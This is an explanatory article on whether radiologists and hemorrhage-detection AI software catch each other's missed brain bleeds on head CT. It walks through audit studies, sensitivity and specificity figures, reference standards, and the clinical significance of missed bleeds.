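# Do radiologists and hemorrhage detection AI catch each other's missed brain bleeds?

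## What do the radiologist and the software each do with a head CT?

An intracranial hemorrhage, or bleed, is bleeding inside the skull, whether in the brain tissue, the fluid-filled ventricles at the brain's centre, or the spaces between the brain's coverings. It can follow a blow to the head, a stroke or a burst aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Doctors who suspect a bleed almost always begin with a noncontrast head CT, a scan done without injected dye. A radiologist reads the scan and writes a report. Since the late 2010s, many hospitals have also run the scan through software that sends an alert, called a flag, when the images probably show a bleed.

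Radiologists and software both miss bleeds. A hospital that uses both should miss fewer than one that relies on radiologists alone, provided the two miss different bleeds. Much of that benefit disappears if they miss the same ones, or if radiologists dismiss correct flags or read less carefully when no flag appears.

### What a bleed looks like

A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the head absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, and shows denser material as brighter. The brain's grey matter measures roughly 40 units. Fresh blood usually measures 50 to 65, according to *Virtual non-calcium dual-energy CT*, so it appears as a bright patch against the darker brain. A large fresh bleed is usually easy to see.

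A brain bleed's shape depends on where it lies. StatPearls (2026), a clinical reference work, lists four broad types. An epidural bleed sits between the skull and the dura, the brain's tough outer covering. A subdural bleed sits just beneath the dura. Subarachnoid blood mixes with the fluid around the brain, and an intraparenchymal bleed lies in the brain tissue itself. Many studies count blood in the ventricles separately. On the scans in *Computed tomography features of spontaneous acute intracranial hemorrhages in a tertiary hospital*, epidural blood was lens-shaped and subdural blood was crescent-shaped, while subarachnoid blood made the normally dark fluid look bright.

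Thin and small bleeds are harder to detect. A film of blood a few millimetres thick may lie against the skull, which is much brighter than blood, or along the falx and the tentorium, two fairly bright folds of dura. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues, 2021) examined 29 bleeds that radiology reports had missed, and 20 of them measured less than 5 mm. Calcium deposits start at about 70 Hounsfield units, so a faint one can be mistaken for blood.

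The age of a bleed also affects how it looks on CT. Blood stays bright for about a week, then fades, and by four weeks it is darker than the surrounding brain, according to *CT Imaging in Neurocritical Care*. In between, it nearly matches the brain. *Rogue AI*, a collection of cautionary cases, includes a patient with fading subdural bleeds on both sides of the head whose scan the software classified as normal.

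### How a radiologist reads the scan

A radiologist looks for anything that might explain the patient's condition, not only a bleed. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,153 emergency head CTs in Geneva. Doctors ordered 57% of them mainly for a suspected bleed, 35% for a suspected stroke from a blocked vessel, and the rest for other brain disease. The radiologist knows the reason for the scan and can interpret an ambiguous white line differently if the patient has just fallen downstairs.

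The radiologist reads the whole head, usually in axial (horizontal slices), coronal (seen from the front) and sagittal (seen from the side) planes. The extra planes help in particular places, such as the floor of the middle cranial fossa, the hollow beneath the temporal lobe. The artery behind many epidural bleeds enters the skull there, and *Neuroimaging of Traumatic Brain Injury* advises looking carefully at that area on coronal images.

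Earlier scans also help radiologists. In Basel, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues found that the bleeds their software did not flag tended to be fading ones (*Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, 2022). Radiologists had made those diagnoses by comparing the scans with outside examinations that reached the hospital's archive after the patient was admitted. The software could not make this comparison.

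Often two people read the scan in turn. In Geneva, a resident, a doctor still training in radiology, is on duty around the clock and writes a preliminary report. An attending, a fully qualified radiologist, then checks it, and the approved version becomes the final report. Emergency doctors may act on the preliminary report. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* describes the risk that a patient with a headache goes home after a normal first reading, and up to 36 hours later the final reading reveals a bleed.

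How often a second reader changes a report depends on what counts as a change. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 CT and MRI reports from all parts of the body, but only 1.8% of the reports contained a major discrepancy. The radiologist compared with the software may be a resident working overnight or a neuroradiologist (a specialist in brain imaging) reading the scan the next day, and the software will look more useful when compared with whichever of them misses more.

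### How the software produces a flag

Kundisch and colleagues describe the steps in a commercial program from the Israeli company Aidoc, which they ran on 4,946 emergency scans from a Berlin trauma centre and 17 hospitals in its remote-reading network. The program first rejects scans that are unfit for analysis because of severe motion blur, strong metal artifacts or too narrow a field of view. It rejected 46 in Berlin.

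A neural network then processes the scan as a three-dimensional volume. Its developers trained it on scans with the bleeds already outlined, and it outputs a map of where blood may be. The program extracts candidate regions from that map, and a second stage classifies each one as positive or negative, using features from the network's last layer together with older image-processing methods. This stage is meant to remove false candidates such as calcium, blood vessels and streaks that bone leaves in the image, but some get through. When Pedrini and colleagues tested the same company's software in Geneva, thickened dura along the falx or tentorium accounted for 35 of 101 false flags.

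If even one candidate region remains, the software flags the whole scan and notifies the radiologist's workstation. Pedrini and colleagues suggest that needing only one region explains why the software flagged 95% of the scans with blood at multiple sites, compared with 69% of those with blood at a single site.

Developers also have to choose how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it. A lower cutoff misses fewer bleeds but raises more false alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of a product from the Australian company Annalise, FDA (2023), lists results at several cutoffs. For acute subdural and epidural bleeds on thin-slice scans, the software detected 91.4% of the bleeds at the lowest cutoff and correctly left 86.7% of the scans without one unflagged. At the highest cutoff, the figures were 86.5% and 96.9%.

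The software only checks whether the scan shows a bleed. According to Kundisch and colleagues, such programs usually analyze only axial images, and the Aidoc network does not consider the patient's history or earlier scans. The US definition of triage and notification software, which FindLaw reproduces, covers programs that alert clinicians to an urgent scan without marking a location in the original image or removing any case from the reading queue. Under the rule printed in the Federal Register (2020), ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases".

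Under the Annalise clearance, the results are not intended to rule out a finding or to be the sole basis for clinical decisions. A March 2026 clearance for a related stroke product sets the same limits (Innolitics, 2026), so the restriction is still current. The lack of a flag is therefore not official assurance that a scan shows no bleed. At Singapore General Hospital, flagged scans are labeled "ICH positive" and the others show no reading (Yap, 2026, *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*). A radiologist may still take the missing label as a sign that there is no bleed.

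### Four outcomes for a real bleed

As a made-up example, suppose a hospital performs 1,000 head CTs and 100 of them show a real bleed. A radiologist and the software each assess every scan without knowing what the other found.

| 100 scans with a real bleed | Software flags the scan | Software does not flag the scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist reports a bleed** | Both catch it: 83 | Only the radiologist catches it: 10 |
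| **Radiologist reports no bleed** | Only the software catches it: 5 | Neither catches it (a joint miss): 2 |

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that a reader detects. The radiologist's is 93% (83 + 10) and the software's is 88% (83 + 5). Together they detect 98 of the 100 bleeds, so the hospital can gain at most five from the software, the ones in the lower left cell that only the software detects. In the actual Berlin data, bleeds that only the software detected added about 12% to those in the reports.

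Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that a reader correctly calls negative. If the software wrongly flags 45 of the 900 bleed-free scans, its specificity is 95%. Suppose the radiologist raises no false alarms. The software then flags 50 scans that the radiologist reads as free of bleeding (discordant flags), and only five of those flags are right. Because bleeds are uncommon, even a small error rate on normal scans yields more false flags than correct flags on bleeds that the radiologist missed.

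Yap gives the Singapore software's sensitivity as 93.1%, which means that it failed to flag 6.9% of the real bleeds. Yap mistakenly describes this 6.9% as the share of flagged cases that were false positives, which sensitivity does not measure. In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues found a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 99.6% for residents, compared with 84.0% and 94.4% for the software.

All these percentages depend on a reference standard, the diagnosis that a study treats as correct. Seyam and colleagues used the final radiology report. If the invented hospital did the same, the seven bleeds that the radiologist missed would not be counted as bleeds. The radiologist's sensitivity would be 100% by definition, and the software's five extra catches would count as false positives. Pedrini and colleagues also used final reports, but this was fairer because they were testing residents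 against the attendings who checked their work.

Kundisch and colleagues instead sent disputed scans to a neuroradiologist who knew neither result. This method can find bleeds that the software caught and the report missed. Nobody looked again at the scans on which the report and software agreed, so it can't find bleeds that both missed, and the team therefore called its miss rates estimates. For the Annalise clearance, at least two neuroradiologists assessed every test scan, and a third settled disagreements. Only a fresh look at every scan can fill the lower right cell of the table.

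Even a panel is limited to what CT can show. *Comparative Study of Antemortem Computed Tomography (CT) Findings With Autopsy Findings* compared CT and autopsy findings in 34 people with fatal head injuries. Pathologists found subarachnoid blood in 29 of them, but the CT findings included it in only 16. Some of that blood may have appeared after the scan, and the injuries were very severe, so the gap doesn't carry over to ordinary emergency patients. Still, a CT scan that shows no bleed doesn't prove that the patient has none.

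### Three ways of combining the two

Hospitals can use a flag to sort the reading queue so that radiologists read flagged scans sooner. In Singapore, a flag triggers a text message to the neuroradiologist and the treating doctor, and the neuroradiologist then reviews that scan ahead of the others. The Annalise software never moves a scan down the list, but an unflagged scan can still wait longer when flagged scans move ahead of it.

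They can also show the result during the reading. In Basel, an alert with the flagged image appeared on the radiologist's workstation, so the radiologist could inspect the suspicious spot before finishing the report. The order of the queue did not change. In practice this overlaps with sorting, since a radiologist who opens a scan because of an alert already knows what the software found. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of such arrangements, raises the concern that trainees in particular lose the chance to form their own first impression.

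The software can also check finished reports. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, a team at the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne ran the Aidoc software on 2,916 scans that already had reports. A neuroradiologist then reviewed the scans that the software had flagged but radiologists had reported as negative. The 2026 review describes an automated version, in which a language-processing program compares the report with the software's finding and alerts the radiologist only if they conflict. The radiologist's first reading stays independent of the software, but any correction comes later, possibly after the patient has gone home.

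The four-outcome table fits this last arrangement best because it assumes two separate verdicts. Pedrini and colleagues also kept the verdicts separate in Geneva, by storing the software's results in an archive that the radiologists could not open. If radiologists can see whether the software flagged a scan before they finish the report, their verdict can change. A flag may lead them to catch a bleed they would have overlooked, which moves it into the "both" cell, and the absence of a flag may lead them to overlook one they would have caught, which makes it a joint miss.

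## How many bleeds does the software find that the report missed?

The clearest way to count the extra bleeds the software finds is to check reports that radiologists wrote without seeing its flags. Most of the figures people quote come from two such audits, one from Yale and one from Berlin. Both are several years old, and smaller or newer audits have found a wide range of results around theirs.

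### The Yale and Berlin audits

At Yale, Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues started with 6,565 consecutive noncontrast head CTs from six imaging sites (*Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer*, 2019; full paper 2021). Radiologists had reported 5,585 of these scans as free of bleeding. The team ran the software on only those scans, and it flagged 28. Three neuroradiologists reviewed the 28 together and agreed that 16 showed a bleed. According to *ICH Diagnosis* (2020), a trade-press summary, the missed bleeds were most often over the convexity, the outer curve of the brain beneath the skull, and beside the falx.

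Kundisch and colleagues ran the same company's software on every scan, whatever the report said, so they could also count the bleeds the software missed. They studied 4,946 emergency scans from May to September 2020, 45% of them from the 17 remote hospitals. The report and the software both found a bleed on 205 scans and disagreed on 162. One of two neuroradiologists read each disputed scan without knowing either result, and the two discussed the uncertain ones. They confirmed a bleed on 62 of the disputed scans, including 29 that only the software had found and 33 that only the report had found. Of the other 100, the software had wrongly flagged 88, the reports had wrongly described a bleed on ten, and two stayed undecided.

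A flag counted as correct only if the neuroradiologist agreed with at least one of the spots the software marked. Otherwise, a flag on a calcified vessel could have counted as correct because the scan had a small bleed somewhere else.

Calcium caused many of the 88 false flags. Twenty-four came from unusual calcifications or dense spots in the brain tissue, or from surgical patches in the dura. Ordinary calcifications, such as those in the falx or the pineal gland, caused 18, streak artifacts from bone 16, tumors 14 and blood vessels seven. The other nine had several causes. Someone using the software to check the Berlin reports would have had to reopen about four scans for each missed bleed, compared with fewer than two at Yale.

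### The same bleeds as four different percentages

The Berlin result appears in print as 0.6%, as 10.9% and as 12.2%. All three figures describe the same 29 bleeds.

| Missed bleeds that the software found, as a share of: | Yale (16 bleeds) | Berlin (29 bleeds) |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 0.24% of 6,565 | 0.6% of 4,946 |
| Scans with a negative report | 0.29% of 5,585 | 0.6% of about 4,700 |
| All known bleeds | 1.6% of 996 | 10.9% of 267 |
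| Bleeds already in the reports | 1.6% of 980 | 12.2% of 238 |

A hospital can use the first row to estimate how many extra bleeds to expect. At Berlin's rate, 10,000 emergency head CTs would yield about 59, and at Yale's rate about 24. The third row better reflects how often a report misses a real bleed, which is what a patient would want to know. The fourth row measures the gain over what radiologists found unaided. It is always a little higher than the third because its denominator leaves out the missed bleeds.

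Rao and colleagues call their 1.6% the radiologists' false negative rate. The figure matches 16 missed bleeds divided by 996, the total of those 16 and the 980 scans with a positive report. That calculation assumes that all 980 positive reports were correct and that the software caught every bleed the reports had missed. The second assumption is weaker, because in Berlin the software failed to flag 12.4% of the known bleeds. The Yale radiologists probably missed some bleeds that nobody has counted, so the 1.6% is best read as a minimum.

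Some papers also mix up the denominators. Kundisch and colleagues describe the Yale software as detecting "only 0.24% of missed ICH" (intracranial hemorrhage), but 0.24% is the share of all scans on which it found a missed bleed. In their systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2024) similarly present 4 of 347 and 2 of 5,965 as shares of the bleeds that radiologists had missed, but 347 and 5,965 are numbers of scans. Berlin's 12.2% is about fifty times Yale's 0.24%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The difference is about 2.4-fold per scan and about sevenfold per known bleed.

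### Which bleeds each side missed in Berlin

| | Missed by the report (29) | Missed by the software (33) |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | | |
| Under 5 mm | 20 | 16 |
| 5 mm or more | 8 | 17 |
| **Type** | | |
| Subarachnoid | 13 | 13 |
| Subdural | 9 | 3 |
| Epidural | 0 | 3 |
| In the brain tissue | 2 | 3 |
| In the ventricles | 1 | 1 |
| More than one type | 3 | 10 |
| **Nearest structure** | | |
| Skull vault | 7 | 16 |
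| Falx | 9 | 3 |
| Brain tissue | 10 | 12 |
| Other | 3 | 2 |

(One bleed that the report missed has no recorded size or type.)

The reports mostly missed small bleeds, and nearly a third of their misses lay along the falx. Half of the software's misses lay directly under the skull vault, where bone artifacts are common. Half of its misses measured 5 mm or more, and the largest was 18 mm across. Kundisch and colleagues tested whether size, location or nearby structures predicted a miss by the reports or the software and found no statistically significant association, but with about 30 misses each, the study could have detected only a very strong one. They suggest that people overlook small bright spots, while the software's chance of detecting a bleed depends less on its size. If they are right, that would be a good reason to use both.

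Seniority made no visible difference to the miss rate. Neuroradiologists missed 10.0% of the bleeds on the scans they read, other consultants 11.4% and residents 9.8%. However, the residents were experienced, and the neuroradiologists' figure is based on only four missed bleeds.

The most quoted detail is that 25 of the 29 bleeds the reports missed were on scans from outside regular working hours, meaning weekends or weekdays between 4:30 pm and 7:30 am. Those hours make up 73% of the week, so about 21 of the 29 would have fallen there if the misses had been spread evenly across the week. Kundisch and colleagues also point out that most emergency head scans take place during on-call shifts. The timing is therefore not strong evidence that tired or overstretched readers miss more bleeds. To show that readers miss more outside regular hours, one would have to compare the misses with the number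 of bleeds scanned in each period.

There is better evidence that workload matters. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) found that the error rate of neuroradiologists at a large US academic center rose with the number of scans they read in a shift. Whatever the cause of the Berlin pattern, a check that runs only in office hours would come late for most of those patients.

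### Why did Berlin find more than Yale?

Among scans reported as negative, the Berlin software found missed bleeds about twice as often as Yale's did. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only once or twice in a hundred such comparisons, so the two audits probably differed in some way that affected the result.

About 15% of Yale's scans showed a bleed, compared with 5% of Berlin's, so having fewer bleeds to miss does not explain Yale's lower miss rate. A difference in patients is a likelier explanation. Berlin excluded 2,447 routine examinations and kept only emergencies. A series that includes inpatients will contain many repeat scans of bleeds that doctors already know about, and a radiologist is unlikely to overlook a bleed described in an earlier report. At the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne, 30% of inpatient head scans showed a bleed, compared with 6% of emergency scans, and radiologists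 there said that many of the inpatient scans were repeats. If Yale's series had a similar mix, these easy cases would have raised its total of known bleeds, which could explain much of the sevenfold gap per known bleed but less of the gap per negative report.

The reports differed too. The Berlin team audited initial reports, many of them written for hospitals that rely on remote reading. The review was also stricter at Yale, where three neuroradiologists had to reach a consensus, while in Berlin one was usually enough. That difference could decide whether a faint 2 mm streak counts as a bleed.

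The software itself may have behaved differently at the two sites. It flagged 0.5% of the scans reported as negative at Yale and 2.5% in Berlin. Among scans without a bleed, it falsely flagged about 0.2% at Yale and 1.9% in Berlin. A program that flags scans as rarely as it did at Yale will also miss more faint bleeds.

Something similar happened within a single hospital in the Melbourne audit, *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*. The software raised only ten definite false flags on the scans reported as negative in a set of 2,916 old scans. When the same hospital tested it on 1,446 new scans shortly afterwards, it raised 40. A stricter cutoff for the audits would explain both the Yale and the Melbourne figures. This is a guess, but if it is right, Yale's count of 16 bleeds partly reflects the cutoff its team used.

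### What counts as a missed bleed?

The Melbourne audit also shows how much the number of missed bleeds depends on what counts as a miss. The software flagged 20 scans with negative reports. Ten were false flags and one was uncertain, which left nine scans with real blood. Two of the nine were extra reconstructions, and a separate report described the bleed. Three more showed the blood that doctors expect after brain surgery. Of the last four patients, two had already had another scan, which showed that the blood had cleared, and two had had no follow-up.

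The paper's headline figure counts only those last two patients, or 0.07% of scans. Counting all four unreported bleeds gives 0.14%, and counting all nine scans with blood gives 0.31%, slightly above Yale's figure. The team estimates that its hospital, which does about 20,000 head CTs a year, misses 13 or 14 bleeds in that time. Counting all four unreported bleeds would double that estimate. The number is small either way, and the radiologists collectively thought the software solved a problem their department did not have.

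None of these counts include bleeds that both the report and the software missed. Kundisch and colleagues consider the chance of a bleed "vanishingly small" in the 4,579 Berlin scans that both called negative. But if one in 500 of those scans contained a bleed, there would be nine more missed bleeds, and the reports' miss rate would rise from 10.9% to 13.8%.

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) does not report how many bleeds the software found that the original reports missed, although the audit collected the data needed to count them. Thirty radiologists reviewed 1,315 scans from a British remote-reading company, together with the original reports and the software's results. The company handled reviewers' disagreements with the original reports through its usual procedure, and the audit did not analyze them. The reviewers marked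 two of the software's 96 correct flags as impressive catches of subtle bleeds, but the paper does not report whether the original radiologists had missed them.

### Smaller and newer audits

The two audits in the review by Agarwal and colleagues had very different results. At Geisinger, a US health system, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, used software to move suspicious routine scans up the reading queue. A neuroradiologist blinded to the study reread 34 apparent false flags and found four bleeds. In Toronto, Salehinejad, Kitamura and colleagues (2021), in *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability*, tested their own program on every noncontrast head CT from one emergency department in 2019. It flagged 313 scans with negative reports, and a panel of three neuroradiologists found a missed bleed on two of them. That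 is about nine scans reopened per corrected report at Geisinger and 157 in Toronto.

The Toronto panel could see the original report, earlier scans and any follow-up scans. This helps distinguish a bleed from a calcification that has looked the same for years. It may have led the panel to reject spots that a blinded reader would have accepted, but it may equally have made the panel more accurate.

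Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi (2022), in *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)*, ran the Aidoc software on 1,936 scans in Rochester, New York, and it flagged 381 as positive. Radiologists could see only a random half of those flags in their worklists while they worked. A language-processing program then searched the final reports for conflicts with the software's results and found 29. In six of these, the report did mention the bleed, but the program had misclassified it. A neuroradiologist reviewed the other 23 and confirmed six missed bleeds.

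Five of the six missed bleeds were on the 191 scans with a hidden flag, and one was on the 190 scans with a visible flag. Fewer misses with visible flags is what one would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant and would disappear if two or three cases shifted. The five misses with hidden flags came from roughly half of the 1,936 scans, a rate of about 0.5%, which is close to the Berlin yield. If visible flags do prevent misses, audits of reports written without the software overstate how many missed bleeds a later check would find at a hospital that already shows flags during reading.

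Three newer studies allow a similar count. In Würzburg, *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm for the detection* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compared a Siemens prototype with final reports on scans from 2020 to 2022. In Moscow, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of scans from 67 hospitals, where radiologists could choose to look at the software's results. The third is the Geneva study by Pedrini and colleagues. The table compares all three with the Toronto study.

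| Study | Scans | Missed bleeds that the software found | Share of scans | Share of known bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salehinejad and colleagues | 5,965 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Tombach and colleagues | 2,960 | 12 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Khoruzhaya and colleagues | 3,409 | 12 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Pedrini and colleagues, residents' reports | 2,153 | 6 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Pedrini and colleagues, final reports | 2,153 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

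The two Geneva rows cover the same scans, before and after attendings approved the reports. Residents missed 12 bleeds in their preliminary reports, and the software flagged six of them. A senior radiologist reviewed the flagged images and found 101 false flags but no bleed that the final reports had missed. The software would therefore be useful in Geneva in the hours between the preliminary and final reports.

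The Würzburg count is less reliable than Berlin's. One radiologist settled every disagreement and knew what both the report and the software had concluded. The 12 cases also include bleeds "missed or not documented" by the original radiologist, who may have seen a trace of old blood and not thought it worth mentioning. The software raised 101 false flags in Würzburg too, so about one in nine of the flags that disagreed with the report was right.

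The Moscow experts also knew both results. The 12 bleeds in their count went unreported even though the software had found them and its output was available. These cases reflect how radiologists use the software as much as what it can detect.

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues ran three products on 4,027 Swedish emergency scans. At least one product found each of eight bleeds that two radiologists had both missed. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025), the software found the one bleed that the final reports missed.

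Reports miss more bleeds in some groups of patients. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) covers 495 scans of patients treated for a stroke through a catheter in the blocked artery. The routine reports did not mention the bleed on 16 (8.1%) of the 197 scans that had one, and the software missed eight. The software also wrongly flagged 15.4% of the scans without a bleed, often where normal tissue looked bright beside a dark area of stroke damage.

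Berlin's high miss rate per known bleed is therefore unusual but not unique. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (2023), a study from Sydney, general radiologists' reports detected 88% of bleeds and the software 92%, as judged by expert readers. Human double reading finds errors at a similar rate per scan. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which neuroradiologists rechecked scans that residents had read after hours. They found errors about bleeding in 0.4% of scans in one study and 0.6% in the other. At a hospital where a neuroradiologist already rereads every scan the next morning, the software would mostly find the same kind of error sooner.

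### Did the extra bleeds matter?

Two neurosurgeons in Berlin reviewed the 29 patients whose bleeds the reports had missed. They judged that an initial diagnosis would have changed the care of 16. These 16 had small subdural or subarachnoid bleeds, and doctors would usually have kept them under observation for one to three days. Five of them were taking anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting. Doctors would have paused the drug until a follow-up scan about four weeks later, depending on the patient's other illnesses.

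The known outcomes of the missed bleeds were mild. Two of the 29 patients had died, both of unrelated causes. Six had head CTs after later falls, and those scans showed the old blood being absorbed. An MRI showed one woman's bleed during the same hospital stay. More than seven months had passed by the time of the review, and the neurosurgeons saw no medical reason to call anyone back. The hospital did invite one young man for an MRI because his employer's liability insurer had asked for it.

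For comparison, the team had records for 171 patients with confirmed bleeds at the main hospital, and the original reports had caught most of these bleeds. Of the 171 patients, 18% had surgery and 17% died in the hospital. Most bleeds that radiologists overlook don't lead to surgery. In Melbourne, too, neither of the two patients without follow-up scans had lasting neurological problems.

These outcomes raise concerns about overdiagnosis, which means finding a real abnormality that leads to tests or treatment but no benefit for the patient. If a 3 mm film of blood would have cleared unnoticed, flagging it means a hospital stay, a second CT scan and a worrying diagnosis that don't help the patient. Kundisch and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider such care for mild head injuries unnecessary and a poor use of resources. That criticism is aimed at cases like the six patients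 whose blood was clearing without treatment.

The team replies that most studies still recommend observing patients with small bleeds, because some get worse later, and that patients on anticoagulants are at particular risk. Their blood clots less easily, so a small bleed is more likely to grow, and doctors who don't know about it will let them keep taking the drug. Doctors who do know can decide whether to pause the drug, though pausing it leaves patients less protected against the clots it was meant to prevent.

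The Berlin review can't show how much harm the misses caused or could have caused. The neurosurgeons judged what care the patients would have received, and more care does not always mean a better outcome. The team also had patient records only from the main hospital, although 45% of the scans came from elsewhere. An audit of just 29 patients could easily include no disasters even if one in 50 missed bleeds led to one.

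The need to catch a small bleed is clearest when a doctor is about to give a clot-dissolving drug. A patient with a suspected stroke from a blocked vessel can receive the drug only within about 3 to 4.5 hours of the first symptoms and, as Wismüller and colleagues note, only after a head CT has shown no bleeding. An overlooked bleed could make the drug dangerous. To help that patient, the software would have to flag the bleed before the injection, so a check that runs after the final report would usually come too late.

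## Do radiologists catch the bleeds that the software misses?

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that software detects 94.5% of brain bleeds on average. That leaves five or six in every hundred for radiologists to find without a flag. Many studies can't show whether radiologists find them, because the choice of reference standard determines the answer in advance.

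### When the report counts as the truth

The Basel study by Seyam and colleagues used the final radiology report as the reference standard. The software detected 87.2% of the bleeds in those reports, so it missed about 55. Radiologists had, by definition, caught all 55.

Any bleed that only the software found would be counted among its 157 false positives. The Basel team attributed 46 of these to artifacts or unclear spots. One was a bright line 2 mm thick along the falx. It may well have been harmless, but nearly a third of the bleeds missing from the Berlin reports also lay along the falx.

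Radiologists' false alarms distort the count too. If a report describes a bleed that isn't there, the software's correct negative result counts as a "miss", and the radiologist gets credit for catching it. The Berlin reports contained ten such false alarms, along with 33 real bleeds that the software had missed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir, 2026) compared a Turkish program with the signed radiology reports on 375 emergency scans from 2025. The program missed 14 of the 235 bleeds that radiologists reported. The radiologists had not seen the program's results, so it could not have influenced their reports. But a single radiologist's reading was usually treated as correct, because a second radiologist checked a scan only if the treating doctors raised a concern.

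*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes how Savage and colleagues (2024) checked 9,954 scans. They accepted the result wherever the software and the radiologist's report agreed, and neuroradiologists reviewed the 447 scans on which the two differed. As in the Berlin audit, this method can confirm bleeds that only the software caught but can't find bleeds that both missed, so radiologists appear to catch every bleed that the software missed.

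Tombach and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their Würzburg study. The software missed 20 of the 314 bleeds, and the reports should have caught all 20, because only disputed scans were reread. However, the paper also lists 15 bleeds that the reports missed, and the software found only 12 of those. If both missed the other three, the reports caught 17 of the 20, but the paper does not explain how those three were discovered.

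### Studies that show who caught what

*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, by Mabit and colleagues in Poitiers, comes closer to an answer. Two radiologists, one an experienced neuroradiologist, reviewed all 682 scans of patients with head injuries. They could read the original reports but not the software's results. They found 98 bleeds, 11 of which the software had missed. The final reports had missed only one bleed, which the software had flagged, so the reports must have included all 11 bleeds that the software missed.

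The 11 bleeds the software missed were mild. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon graded them on NIRIS, a scale from 0 to 4 for how serious a head injury looks on the scan. Ten were grade 1. The other was grade 2, a little blood in the ventricles of an 83-year-old man who had fallen, and he went home after four days. None of the 11 patients had surgery. Two died in the hospital, one of a stroke from a blocked vessel and the other of a lung complication of COVID-19.

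During the day and evening, the Poitiers radiologists could see the software's result as they read. When the software detected nothing, it displayed "no findings", so seeing the result can't have helped them make their 11 catches.

At night, residents wrote their preliminary reports without the software. They read 164 scans, 21 of which showed a bleed, and detected 18 (85.7%). The software detected 19, 17 of which the residents also detected. The residents caught one of the two bleeds the software missed, and the senior radiologist who checked the reports in the morning caught the other.

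In a much larger count from Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues found that the software missed 53 of 331 bleeds and that residents, who could not see its results, caught 47 of the 53 (89%). The residents caught all seven small bleeds in the brain tissue that the software had missed. The six bleeds that both missed were four patches of subarachnoid blood and two thin, fresh subdural bleeds. The true catch rate may be a little lower, because the attendings who set the reference standard were checking the residents' reports and may have overlooked some of the same bleeds.

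In Moscow, Khoruzhaya and colleagues found that the software missed 45 of 1,101 bleeds and radiologists caught all 45. Two experts classified every scan in the sample, so they could have found bleeds that both the software and the radiologists missed, but they recorded none. However, the experts knew the software's and the radiologists' results, and two negative results may have made them less willing to call a faint spot a bleed. Even if the count is right, 45 catches out of 45 are statistically compatible with radiologists missing up to about 8% of the bleeds the software doesn't flag.

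### When a study gives only two sensitivities

Other papers report how many bleeds the software and the radiologists each missed, but not whether they missed the same ones. In *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, by Endler and colleagues in Salzburg, the only bleeding on 31 scans was a scatter of tiny spots in the stroke-damaged tissue. The software and the radiology reports each identified 26 of these, but they may have missed the same five scans or ten different ones. Across all 197 bleeds, the software missed eight and the reports missed 16, so the neuroradiologists may have caught anywhere from none to all eight of the software's misses.

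The same problem affects *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, the Sydney study of a program called VeriScout. A neuroradiologist reviewed all 527 scans blind, and a third radiologist helped settle any disagreement with the original report. Sensitivity was 0.92 for the software and 0.88 for the general radiologists' reports. By those figures, the software missed six bleeds and the reports missed about nine. Only one catch is certain, because the software missed one of the 14 subarachnoid bleeds and the reports included all 14.

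In Sydney, the radiologists and the software probably missed some of the same bleeds. Four of the software's six misses were in the brain tissue, a group that included pinpoint bleeding within strokes and tumors. In their original reports, radiologists did not always count such blood as a hemorrhage. They also described some old subdural bleeds as hygromas (collections of clear fluid) and small amounts of blood after surgery as normal postoperative change. In these cases the radiologist had often seen the abnormality but given it another name, so the sensitivity of 0.88 doesn't mean that general radiologists failed to notice 12% of the bleeds.

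Sometimes the totals at least show the minimum number of the software's misses that a reader caught. Antulov and colleagues tested the program RAPID ICH on 844 emergency scans in Esbjerg, Denmark, where two senior neuroradiologists identified 63 bleeds. The software missed eight and a first-year resident missed three, so the resident caught at least five of the eight bleeds the software missed. Antulov and colleagues recommend testing software against radiologists with varying experience, but this resident was the only reader they compared with the software.

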